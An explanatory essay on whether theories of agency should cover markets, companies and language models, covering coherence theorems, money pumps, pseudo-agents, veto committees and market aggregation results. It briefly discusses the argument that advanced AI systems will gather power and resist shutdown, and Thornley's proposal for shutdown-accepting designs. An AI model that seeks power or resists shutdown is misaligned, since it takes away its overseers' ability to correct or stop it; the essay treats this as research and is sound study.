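# Markets, organisations and language models as pseudo-agents: should a theory of agents cover them?

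## What is an agent, and what is a pseudo-agent?

In the plainest sense, an agent is something that acts to bring about what it wants. Agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that works mostly with mathematics and philosophy, tries to define exactly what it takes for a system to have goals and beliefs, and what having them implies about its behaviour. The field's central model, taken from economics and decision theory, is an ideal agent that has one consistent set of preferences and always acts on it. Markets, companies and language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) also push the world towards particular outcomes, but none of them fits this ideal. Researchers disagree about whether a theory of agents should cover such systems.

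### Preferences and utility

Decision theorists describe an agent by its preferences: which of two options it would pick if it could have either. Actions seldom have sure results, so the options are usually lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences of a sufficiently orderly kind amount to a single scale of value. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four conditions that their theorem needs:

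- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X, or both.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and some third lottery Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z beats Y when X is likely enough, and loses to Y when Z is likely enough.

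An agent meets all four conditions if and only if some function $u$, which gives every outcome $o$ a number, reproduces its choices. It then likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

$$\sum_o p_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o p_Y(o)\,u(o),$$

where $p_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ under lottery X. The function $u$ is the agent's utility function, and each sum is an expected utility. If a week in the mountains has utility 10, a week by the sea 6 and a week at home 0, then a coin toss between mountains and home is worth 5, and the agent goes to the sea. A utility maximiser is a system that always picks the option scoring highest on one fixed scale of this kind, given its beliefs. It need not do any sums. Only its choices count.

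An agent that has to choose between two options doesn't necessarily have complete preferences. In Thornley's example, someone must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If a dollar is added to the egg, a person who was exactly indifferent would take the egg, because any bonus breaks an exact tie. Most people would still prefer neither, which means they have a gap in their preferences, and completeness forbids gaps. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an eater who keeps whichever pizza they already have, pepperoni or mushroom, and will never trade one for the other. No scale of value over toppings describes this eater, who nonetheless loses nothing by the habit. Such preferences are called incomplete because they leave some pairs of options unranked, so that the system keeps whichever option it has.

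### Money pumps and coherence arguments

The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent whose preferences violate it can be led to lose money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example set in a dean's office in 1955. A new recruit holds contract A, a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. Contract B is an associate professorship at 5,500 dollars, and contract C is an assistant professorship at 6,000. The recruit prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the higher rank means only slightly lower pay, but prefers C to A, because there the difference in pay is large. The dean charges 20 dollars a swap. The recruit pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The recruit now holds the original contract, is 60 dollars poorer, and would still pay to swap it for C.

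A recruit who knows all three offers in advance can avoid the loss in this version by reasoning backwards. If they hold B at the last offer, they will pay to return to A, and they prefer C to A minus the fees, so they should stop at C. Gustafsson reorders the offers so that foresight no longer protects the recruit. The dean first offers to let the recruit keep A for a small fee and end the matter there. If the recruit refuses, the dean offers B, and if the recruit refuses that too, the dean offers C. At the last offer the recruit would take C over A, so the second offer is really a choice between B and C, and the recruit would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and A minus the fee. Since the recruit prefers A to B by some margin, they will pay if the fee is small enough, even though they know they could keep A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

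Gustafsson concludes that a rational person does not have preferences that run in a circle. AI safety researchers have used the same reasoning to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. In Thornley's account, a coherence argument starts from the claim that any agent whose choices do not fit expected utility theory is liable to choose a course of action that is worse for it in some respect and better in none. The next premise is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose such courses of action, and the conclusion is that they will act as utility maximisers. People who use the argument typically infer from this that these systems will gather power and resist shutdown.

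Thornley denies the opening claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem contains nothing about losses or exploitation. Money-pump arguments do, but they depend on assumptions, and Thornley thinks they fail at completeness. Take an agent with a gap between A and B, and a gap between B and a slightly worse version of A. It may swap A for B and then B for the worse A without acting against a preference, but it doesn't have to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. An agent that knows the coming offers, can reason backwards and has transitive strict preferences can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences, and no money pump for completeness works on it. This also undermines Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, which all assume completeness.

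Gustafsson has a partial answer, since he assumes through most of the book that only the options still available bear on what it is rational to choose now, whereas Thornley's agent also considers the options it refused. The two disagree about what rationality requires, but Thornley seems more likely to be right about how machines will behave, because an engineer can give a machine a memory of refused options. The case against circular preferences holds up better, since each step of the reordered money pump uses only strict preferences and doesn't assume completeness. Coherence arguments therefore give some reason to expect advanced systems to avoid circular preferences, but much less reason to expect them to have a single scale of value.

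### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a much looser idea of an agent. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can work from its physical make-up, from what it was designed to do, as people do with an alarm clock, or from the intentional stance. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player does this when predicting that a computer opponent won't take the knight because it can see that it would lose its rook. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in quantity.

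The method works a little on nearly everything. Dennett applies it to clams, to apple trees, which he describes as cautious about concluding that spring has come, and to a lectern, which he describes as wanting to stay where it is. He rules the lectern out because the stance adds nothing there. Everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its desires to match. Where the stance does add something, he argues that its success is a fact about the world, not just a convenience. In his example, Martians who could track every particle on Wall Street would still miss something if they did not see that countless different finger movements all count as ordering 500 shares of General Motors.

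Agency in this sense comes in degrees. Dennett starts from perfect rationality and revises downwards as the case requires, so a system can sometimes violate the four conditions and still be an agent. His thermostat example starts at the low end of the scale. A simple thermostat's states are only loosely about heat, since the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As it gains the ability to see shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, it becomes steadily harder to imagine it doing anything but heating a room. Dennett says that at some point in this process it has beliefs about heat.

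### Pseudo-agents

The term "pseudo-agent" comes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looked for weaknesses in the argument that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The argument depends on AI systems being goal-directed, which she noticed could mean more than one thing. A utility maximiser has a reason to want control of almost anything, because almost any resource could advance its goal slightly. But a system can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every good opportunity to do so. Grace calls machines that push towards particular goals without being utility maximisers pseudo-agents, and the term applies equally well to other things that behave this way.

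On her account, every goal-directed thing that physically exists is a pseudo-agent. Exact maximisation is computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows too fast for any real computer or brain to finish it. Forty yes-or-no decisions in a row already allow about a trillion plans. "We are all pseudo-agents, at best," she writes. A program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe does maximise within its game, so the claim has to be about goals in the open world, where it is hard to dispute. If people, thermostats and stock exchanges are all pseudo-agents, the label alone is not very informative, and the more useful question is how close a given system comes to the ideal.

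Grace pictures this as a range, and she too starts with a thermostat, followed by one with a better algorithm and one that also works the windows. A system far along the range keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing its owner's culture and building a mining empire. Dennett enriched his thermostat by tying it more closely to one room, whereas Grace's searches ever more widely for ways to get the same result. She thinks humans are perhaps not very far along the range, but near enough to maximisers to be alarming. She also doubts that it is a single range. How consistently a system evaluates its options may have little to do with how inclined it is to rebuild itself to be more consistent, and calling both "more agentic" hides the difference.

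She places what she calls weak pseudo-agents towards the near end. These make some outcome much more likely, but act even less like maximisers than people do. They do not look for new routes to the outcome or make themselves better at pursuing it. Her example is a machine that consists of a huge number of if-then reflexes. One reflex moves the machine north if its body is in the hallway. Another raises its hands to its waist if they are by its legs and its body is in the kitchen. With enough such rules, the machine might tidy a house every day. It may well fail in an unfamiliar house, since no part of it searches for ways to get houses tidy. Nothing would push it to become more coherent either, unless some of its reflexes happened to make it revise itself.

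Even a system that revises itself may not get closer to the ideal. Grace imagines one that prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas level with oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its view of oranges and pears is inconsistent and lowers oranges to the level of pears, but its preferences are still circular. She suspects that repairs usually go better than this, but says she doesn't know.

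### Three cases and a dispute

A market looks like an agent because it is the textbook example of an inexploitable system, one that no series of trades will leave with strictly less. It falls short of being an agent because, as Wentworth explains, it generally has no utility function. Trading moves wealth between participants, so a market can reach the same prices by two routes but end up with different assets.

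A company looks like an agent because it seeks power and does things far beyond any one person's ability. It falls short of being one because outsiders have only a vague idea of its goals and do not assume that those goals are coherent. Grace makes this last point in arguing that the standard case for AI catastrophe would apply to corporations too.

A language model looks like an agent because its choices can be surprisingly orderly. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models break transitivity less often and fit a utility function better. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios with a one-letter answer, and found transitivity scores between 0.857 and a perfect 1. But a language model falls short of being an agent because the strength of the preferences in that study shifted with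 the order of the options and with the addition of a third portfolio plainly worse than the other two.

Wentworth proposes widening the theory to cover such cases by modelling any inexploitable system, markets included, as a committee of utility maximisers in which every member has a veto. The pizza eater becomes a committee of two, one member who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushrooms, and refuses to trade because one of them would veto it. Abram Demski, also a researcher in agent foundations, uses the term "partial agency" for a different kind of departure, in which systems optimise through some channels of influence and ignore others. There are several competing names for related ideas.

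Theorists who trust the coherence argument think capable systems tend to end up close to utility maximisers. They can therefore hold that the theory of ideal agents describes the systems that matter most, and that present-day companies and language models are rough approximations that need no theory of their own. But if the pressure towards coherence is weak, or stops at incomplete preferences, the theory of ideal agents describes something nobody will ever encounter. Grace points out that any such pressure has finite strength, and that how quickly it would change a given system is an empirical question.

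## Does a market have preferences of its own?

John Wentworth argues in *Why Subagents?* that financial markets generally have no utility function. He recalls in *Why Not Subagents?* that he started by wondering what the utility function of the world's financial markets was. Large financial markets are very hard to exploit, because when someone finds a dependable way to buy low and sell high, others copy it until the profit is gone. If every inexploitable system were a utility maximiser, these markets would have to have a utility function.

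### One offer, two answers

Two traders are enough to show why. Alice and Bob own peppers and mushrooms and nothing else. With $p$ peppers and $m$ mushrooms, their utilities are

$$U_{\text{Alice}} = \ln p + \tfrac12 \ln m, \qquad U_{\text{Bob}} = \tfrac12 \ln p + \ln m.$$

Each of them likes both goods, and cares less about one more of either the more they already have, but Alice leans towards peppers and Bob towards mushrooms. To find how many peppers a trader would give for one more mushroom, divide the utility that a little more mushroom adds by the utility that a little more pepper adds:

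$$\text{Alice: } \frac{1/(2m)}{1/p} = \frac{p}{2m}, \qquad \text{Bob: } \frac{1/m}{1/(2p)} = \frac{2p}{m}.$$

Suppose Alice and Bob together own 60,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. A mushroom is worth about 1.5 peppers in this market if Alice owns nearly everything, and about 6 if Bob does. If an outsider offers three peppers for one mushroom, the market accepts when Alice is rich and refuses when Bob is.

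The total holdings and the offer are the same in both cases. A utility function over total holdings would have to rank 60,003 peppers and 19,999 mushrooms above 60,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms to explain the first answer, and below to explain the second.

A single market can become either kind by trading, so the two cases need not be different markets, like two people with different tastes. Suppose Alice and Bob start out equally rich, which makes a mushroom worth exactly three peppers, and an outsider offers 30,000 peppers for one mushroom. Either trader would accept, so whoever hears of the offer first makes the trade. Whether that is Alice or Bob, the market then holds 90,000 peppers and 19,999 mushrooms. The two then trade with each other until a mushroom costs about 4.1 peppers if Alice took the offer, or about 5.25 if Bob did. A second outsider who offers five peppers for a mushroom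 will therefore find a seller only if Alice took the first offer.

Wentworth calls the distribution of wealth a hidden state because the market's choices depend on it but the traders' total holdings don't reveal it. If there were only two traders, an outsider who knew their tastes could work out from the price how wealth was divided between them, but with millions of traders the price would reveal very little about who owns what.

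### A committee with vetoes

None of this lets anyone exploit the market. Alice and Bob each accept only trades that leave them at least as well off by their own preferences. Suppose they have already made every trade with each other that would help them, and an outsider's offers then leave the pair with strictly less of everything. If neither were worse off, they could have reached the same outcome by themselves with goods left over, so they would still have had helpful trades to make, contrary to the assumption. One of them must therefore be worse off, and would have refused.

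Wentworth uses a veto committee to generalise this to any system whose preferences contain no loops. He draws an arrow from one option to another whenever the system would make that swap. His fuller pizza example has four options: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and both toppings. The eater would swap cheese for anything else, and would swap either single topping for both. No arrow joins pepperoni and mushroom, because the eater keeps whichever of the two they already have.

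A single scale can respect all these arrows, for example by scoring cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3. But this scale ranks mushroom above pepperoni, which the eater doesn't, and exchanging those two scores would fit the arrows just as well. Giving the two toppings the same score doesn't help either, since an indifferent eater would accept a swap in either direction. The solution is to give each member of the committee one of the two scales. Between them, the members veto exactly the swaps that the eater refuses.

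The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of committee members that can reproduce it in this way. It is two for the pizza eater and one for a utility maximiser. Any loop-free preferences over finitely many options have a finite order dimension, but with infinitely many options the committee may have to be infinite.

As an example of preferences that depend on history, Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. To remove the apparent inconsistency, he splits New York into two states, one for each way of getting there. No route leads from one of these New Yorks to the other, so the traveller never has to choose between them and has no preference. In a market, the committee members are the traders, and the wealth distributions work like the two New Yorks. If Bob and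 Alice are traders, neither will hand a fortune to the other, so the market stays with whichever distribution it has.

In a real exchange, the vetoes are implicit and nobody holds a vote. Bob can refuse to take part in any trade that would change his own basket, and he has no objection to other trades because his basket is all he cares about. Alice can therefore sell to someone else without asking him. This account would fail if traders cared about one another's holdings, as a company does when a rival buys up its supplier.

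The theorem has other limits. It covers only choices between definite outcomes, and Wentworth left the case of uncertainty as an open conjecture. This is awkward for a theory of financial markets, where most of what people trade is risk. Economists had already proved something close to the conjecture for lotteries with known probabilities. Roughly, they showed that preferences satisfying all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions except completeness amount to a set of utility functions that must all agree. The theorem also describes only behaviour. Almost any loop-free pattern of choice has some committee that fits it, so finding one is weak evidence about what is inside a system. This matters less for markets, because the traders are known to be there. Whether they would keep using their vetoes if they could sign contracts with one another is a separate question.

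### When a market does behave like one person

Economists have worked on a version of this problem for decades using the idea of a representative agent, a single imagined utility maximiser whose choices match those of a whole market or group. Macroeconomists like this idea because one household is far easier to model than a hundred million.

In the 1950s William Gorman asked when a population's total demand depends only on its total income, so that moving money from one person to another changes nothing. His condition is that, at any given prices, everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way. Alice and Bob fail it, since Alice spends two thirds of any extra wealth on peppers and Bob spends one third. Nearly all real populations fail it too, and Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, judge the condition so restrictive that Gorman's representative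 consumer almost never exists.

Eisenberg (1961) set a weaker requirement by letting the representative consumer change with the distribution of income. He showed that one then exists whenever each person's tastes are homothetic, meaning that someone with twice the budget buys twice as much of everything. The representative's utility from a bundle is the largest product of the members' utilities that can be reached by dividing the bundle among them. Each utility is raised to the power of that person's share of total income, so members with higher incomes count for more.

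Alice and Bob do have homothetic tastes. If Alice holds a share $\beta$ of the wealth, the pair behaves like one consumer with the utility function

$$u(P, M) = P^{(1+\beta)/3}\, M^{(2-\beta)/3},$$

where $P$ and $M$ are the total peppers and mushrooms. A mushroom is then worth $\frac{2-\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{P}{M}$ peppers. With three peppers to a mushroom this gives 1.5 when Alice owns everything, 6 when Bob does, and 3 when they are equally rich. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev found a neat general rule behind such results. Let $E_k$ be the least that person $k$ must spend, at given prices, to get one unit of utility, and $\beta_k$ that person's share of income. Then the representative's cost $E$ satisfies

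$$\ln E = \sum_k \beta_k \ln E_k,$$

which is just an average of the members' log costs, weighted by income.

So a market can have preferences of its own as long as the shares stay fixed, even preferences that no member has. In one of Sandomirskiy and Ushchev's examples, each consumer wants only one good, but together they behave like one person who wants a balanced mixture.

But shares of wealth rarely stay fixed in a market. Bob keeps more of his wealth in mushrooms than Alice does, so a rise in the price of mushrooms makes him relatively richer and the representative's tastes more like his. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev report that Jerison (1984) also proved that, even with fixed incomes, a representative of Eisenberg's kind needs homothetic tastes. Real households don't have them, since richer families spend a smaller fraction of their income on food.

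### Almost anything can happen in the aggregate

The best-known negative result concerns people who own goods and trade them at market prices. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount they want to hold at those prices minus the amount they already own. Adding this up over everyone, for every good, gives the market's excess demand $Z(q)$ at prices $q$. Three properties carry over from individuals to the market:

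- $Z$ is continuous, so small changes in price cause small changes in demand.
- $q \cdot Z(q) = 0$, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.
- $Z(\lambda q) = Z(q)$ for any positive $\lambda$, because only relative prices matter.

The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, developed in the early 1970s, shows that no other property of individual demand has to carry over to the market. In Debreu's version, for any function with these three properties and any minimum price above zero, however low, there is an economy of well-behaved consumers whose excess demand equals that function at all prices above the minimum.

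As Kirman (1992) explained in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, a market made entirely of utility maximisers can therefore choose bundle $x$ when it could have had $y$, and then choose $y$ when it could have had $x$. A textbook consumer never does this. Kirman and Koch (1986) showed that the theorem holds even when all consumers have the same preferences and their incomes differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Mantel showed that it also holds with homothetic tastes. This is consistent with Eisenberg's result because Eisenberg held income shares fixed, whereas in Mantel's economies people's incomes come from the goods they own and so change with prices.

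Kirman thought the representative agent, as macroeconomists used it, deserved "a decent burial". One of his objections bears directly on what it would mean for a market to have preferences. Even when a representative's choices match the group's perfectly, it may prefer situation $a$ to situation $b$ while every member prefers $b$ to $a$. Jerison had constructed a numerical example with two people on fixed shares of income. The representative's preferences summarise what the group buys and need not track how well anyone in it is doing.

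Sandomirskiy and Ushchev give a milder example that is easier to follow. A population spends a third of its money on one good and two thirds on another, whatever the prices. It could consist of many people with identical mixed tastes, or of two people who each want only one of the goods. A new tariff then multiplies the price of the first good by 32 and halves the price of the second. For the representative consumer, this is equivalent to losing half its budget, which is the correct measure if everyone has the same mixed tastes. In the population of two, however, the person who wants only the second good gains more than the other loses. An observer who saw only the market's total purchases could not tell the two populations apart, and so would not know whether the tariff had done good or harm.

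### How much of Wentworth's claim is proved?

Wentworth wrote that economists call his result the "nonexistence of a representative agent". Ryan Kidd, who works in AI safety, and a colleague searched the economics literature for a proof and found none that was general enough. A bounty for such a paper also failed to produce one. They looked mainly at Gorman's work and at a more recent theorem by Yariv and Jackson in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*. That theorem requires the representative to inherit the structure of the population's preferences, which is possible only if everyone's utility is linear in what they receive, so that a tenth pepper is worth as much as the first. This rules out logarithmic utilities like Alice's and Bob's. Kidd and his colleague thought neither result helped much, because both restrict the form of the representative's utility in advance. They wanted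 a theorem that assumed only that the market was coherent.

Less is missing than their search suggests. One counterexample is enough to show that markets *in general* lack a utility function, and Alice and Bob provide one. Debreu's theorem provides many more, and we don't have to guess the form of the representative's utility to use them, because no utility function of any ordinary form fits a market that chooses $x$ over $y$ and then $y$ over $x$. Gorman's condition covers the hidden state. If two traders would spend an extra dollar differently, moving wealth between them changes what the market does at some prices.

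Economics doesn't seem to have a theorem about markets that face one offer after another. Its results describe demand at posted prices, with ownership given at the start, whereas Wentworth's argument depends on trading itself leading to different distributions. The 30,000 peppers did this, but only because the offer was so generous. If outsiders only ever offered Alice and Bob terms they were just willing to accept, neither would gain anything, each one's utility would stay the same, and their combined holdings would depend only on the current price. Past trades affect later holdings when an offer creates a surplus and someone in the market keeps it. In a busy market most surpluses are small, so over short periods a market might look much more like a utility maximiser than the theorems suggest. Neither Wentworth nor the economists say how much more, which would have to be measured.

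### Traders who choose at random

The theorems so far show that rational individuals can form a disorderly group. Kirman noted that a group can also be orderly without its members being rational. He cites an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which sufficiently varied consumers produce a market with a single, stable equilibrium, though Grandmont assumes only that they stay within their budgets.

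According to *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023), Gary Becker showed in 1962 that consumers who choose at random from what they can afford still buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises. Suppose there are two goods and each person spends a budget $b$ on a random mixture of them, with every mixture on the budget line equally likely. If the first good costs $q$, a person can buy at most $b/q$, so the average purchase is $b/(2q)$, which halves when the price doubles. A utility maximiser who always spends half the budget on each good would buy exactly $b/(2q)$, so an economist who saw only the market's total purchases could fit a utility function to a crowd that has no preferences.

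Becker took prices as given. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, added a real trading mechanism, the double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. Their markets had six buyers and six sellers. Each seller had a private cost for every unit, and each buyer had a private value. When the traders were students, prices soon settled in the low eighties, close to the 82 to 86 dollars predicted by the supply and demand curves. None of the students could see those curves.

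Gode and Sunder then replaced the students with twelve copies of a program with a one-line strategy. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and 200 dollars, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value. The programs had no memory, did not learn and did not try to maximise profit. Their only restriction was that they could not propose a deal at a loss.

Such a market is usually measured by its allocative efficiency, which is the traders' combined gains as a percentage of the largest gains possible. Sunder puts the figure at around 99 percent for the random programs, nearly the same as for the students. He and Gode assumed they had made a programming error and spent months looking for it. They found many bugs, but fixing them didn't change the result.

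The explanation is mostly statistical. A buyer who values the good at 150 dollars may bid up to 150, and a buyer who values it at 60 never bids above 60, so the first usually outbids the second. Low-cost sellers undercut high-cost ones in the same way. So the traders with the most to gain are the most likely to trade, though no one is trying to arrange this. Efficiency falls when someone who ought not to trade does so first. In a simplified model with one worthwhile deal and an unlimited number of such traders, Gode and Sunder calculated that expected efficiency could fall to about 80 percent.

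Gode and Sunder concluded that most of the auction's efficiency comes from its structure and not from the traders' motives or intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. They object first that the random traders' prices never really converge. In a typical trading period the standard deviation of those prices was 8.53, compared with 1.70 for human traders and 1.74 for a program that learned from past bids in a simple way. Their second objection is that Gode and Sunder wrongly described the ban on trading at a loss as a budget constraint, which would make it part of the market's rules. A market can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but it can't stop her from paying more than the good is worth to her, because only she knows what it is worth. The ban is therefore a small amount of rationality inside each trader, and efficiency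 fell when Gode and Sunder removed it.

Gjerstad and Shachat seem right about this, though the rules of trading also matter. In the original simulations the traders kept drawing fresh random offers, and *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that when they can't redraw, refusing losses is no longer enough for an efficient result. It is still surprising that, under favourable rules, a market can capture nearly all the available gains when its members can do nothing cleverer than refuse a bad deal. Wentworth's committee relies on the same power of veto. He gave it to utility maximisers, but the veto alone is evidently enough for much of the market's good behaviour.

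A high efficiency score doesn't show that markets have utility functions, because Gode and Sunder's set-up supplied one. Every trader's values were in dollars and did not change as the trader grew richer, so an extra dollar was worth the same to everyone. That satisfies Gorman's condition, so the traders' combined gains serve as a scale of value for the whole market. Alice and Bob have no such common scale. In *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004) moved the random traders to an economy with two goods, which is much closer to the peppers and mushrooms example. The traders still converged on divisions of the goods where nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. But there are many such divisions, some good for Alice and some good for Bob, and chance determines which one random traders end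 up with.

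## Would traders who can sign contracts turn a market into a single agent?

A veto protects the trader who holds it, but a group in which everyone has a veto can miss trades that would have made them all richer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thinks that capable traders would find a way to avoid this, and that their market would behave like one agent. He argued about this with Wentworth and wrote up the argument as a dialogue. By 2023 Wentworth had largely come to agree and was defending Soares's conclusion in print.

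### Two refused trades

Wentworth began by distinguishing being inexploitable from taking every certain gain. Suppose one outsider offers a pepper for a mushroom, while another offers two mushrooms for a pepper. Anyone who accepts both offers ends up one mushroom ahead. A system that refuses both passes up a certain gain, though nobody has taken anything from it. A utility maximiser wouldn't refuse both, because if it turns down the pepper to keep a mushroom it values more, it should be glad to get two mushrooms for a pepper. Wentworth thought that competition makes the owners of valuable resources hard to exploit, but that no similar pressure makes them take every certain gain.

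Soares granted the distinction but said that Wentworth was looking at the wrong outcomes. The natural candidate is a preference over who gets what, and nobody had claimed that a market would have preferences over its total stock of peppers and mushrooms. A market can reasonably treat "Alice gains 25,000 peppers and loses 10,000 mushrooms" differently from the same change in Bob's holdings, so an observer who counts only the totals will think that the market has a hidden state.

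Wentworth replied that the trouble comes back even when outcomes include who owns what. He imagined two offers:

- Alice gives up one pepper, and Bob receives two mushrooms.
- Alice receives three peppers, and Bob gives up two mushrooms.

Alice vetoes the offer in which she would lose a pepper, and Bob vetoes the one in which he would lose two mushrooms. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have neither gained nor lost anything.

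Soares answered that Alice and Bob would accept both offers, Alice would give Bob one of the two extra peppers, and each would end up with one more pepper. Wentworth pointed out that this needs a payment outside the market, since nobody gives a pepper away at market prices. Soares said that traders who want peppers would work hard to set up a way to make such payments, and that they may not need one. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses one dollar, or the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever trade comes up, each expects to gain $499,999.50 without any payment between them.

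The agreement is hard to keep because, once the coin has landed against Bob, he can save a dollar by using his veto. Soares thinks that sufficiently intelligent agents would keep their word without a court to enforce it, because agents who do so end up richer on average. That depends on a contested view in decision theory, that it can be rational to carry out a policy that was good in advance even when the agent would now do better by breaking it. Ordinary traders don't have to rely on this view, because they can sign a contract that a court will enforce.

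The traders also have to divide the gains. Wentworth objected that Alice's and Bob's utilities have no common unit, so the pair can't just choose whatever yields the larger total utility. Soares agreed that their utility functions alone don't determine the division, and said that it also depends on what each of them considers fair.

### A contract about pizza

*Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, turns Soares's reply into a more general argument. The two authors imagine having to share a pizza. Their utilities are:

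| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Occasionally someone offers to trade John and David's current pizza for another, and either of them can veto the trade. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John refuses to go from mushroom to anchovy, and David refuses to go from anchovy to pepperoni.

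In a simple case, John and David get only one offer. Their pizza starts as mushroom or anchovy, with equal chances. They are offered anchovy if it is mushroom, and pepperoni if it is anchovy. If each can veto a trade, they keep the pizza they have, so John expects a utility of 1.5 and David expects 2. But if they sign a contract in advance under which John gives up his veto on anchovy and David gives up his on pepperoni, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, with equal chances. John then expects 2 and David 2.5.

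This plain contract doesn't always work. If the pizza starts as anchovy three times in four, David has to give way three times as often as John, and he would do better to keep his veto. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise. When the two sign, they draw a random number that decides whether David gives up his veto at all. If he gives it up with a probability of one third, both gain:

| Chance of starting with anchovy | Arrangement | John expects | David expects |
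|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Both keep their vetoes | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1/2 | Both give way | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3/4 | Both keep their vetoes | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 3/4 | Both give way | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 3/4 | John gives way, David does so one time in three | 1.5 | 2.75 |

One third is the right number because it leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. Let $m$ and $a$ be the chances of starting with mushroom and anchovy, and let John and David give way with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The contract adds $pm$ to the chance of ending with anchovy and takes away $qa$. If they choose $p$ and $q$ so that

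$$pm = qa,$$

the only net effect is to move a probability of $pm$ from mushroom to pepperoni. Each of them gains $pm$ times the amount by which he prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Here $p = 1$, $m = \tfrac14$ and $a = \tfrac34$, so $q = \tfrac13$ and each gains a quarter of a unit. David and John don't need to know how strongly the other feels, as long as both like pepperoni better than mushroom.

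The general claim concerns strongly incomplete preferences. A system has these if it prefers some option B to another option A, but has no preference between either of them and a third option C. In the example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. Thornley's Fabergé egg, the same egg with a dollar added, and the wedding album form such a trio too. The argument first adds the two missing preferences, so that the system would swap A for C and C for B. If the system then ends up with C more often than before, it adds the preference for C over A only some of the time. If it ends up with C less often, it instead adds the preference for B over C only some of the time. Since the frequency of C changes smoothly with these probabilities, some setting restores it exactly. The net effect is a shift from A to B, which the system preferred from the beginning.

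If a system has no such trio, Wentworth and Lorell show that its options fall into ranked groups, with no preferences between options in the same group. Numbering the groups in order gives a utility function. This is a looser standard than Wentworth used in 2019. The pizza eater in *Why Subagents?* now counts as a utility maximiser who is indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom and needs a small inducement to swap. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because traders who have them always have another contract to sign. The traders will keep signing until no strongly incomplete preferences are left, unless they fail to agree on terms.

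Wentworth and Lorell's proof is informal, and they list several weak points. The proof needs both kinds of offer to occur with some probability, or there is nothing to exchange. People also value pizzas for what they can trade them for. If many vegetarians will swap their sausage pizzas for mushroom, David and John will want a mushroom pizza that neither would choose to eat, and will want it less as time runs out. Wentworth and Lorell think a contract could deal with this by setting a policy that changes with time and new information, but they leave the details to others.

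### When one agent has the gaps

The argument was meant to cover single agents as well as groups. A machine with incomplete preferences would have a reason to rewrite itself, just as John and David have a reason to sign a contract. This mattered to AI safety researchers because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build systems that don't resist being shut down.

Thornley replied that the argument covers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, vetoing any swap that looks bad at the moment. An agent could instead compare whole sequences of trades, and reject a sequence only if another available one ends in something it prefers. Suppose it has a mushroom pizza and knows it will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. It can see that accepting both trades leads to pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom, so it won't stay with mushroom. It gets the benefit of the contract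 while its preferences remain as incomplete as before.

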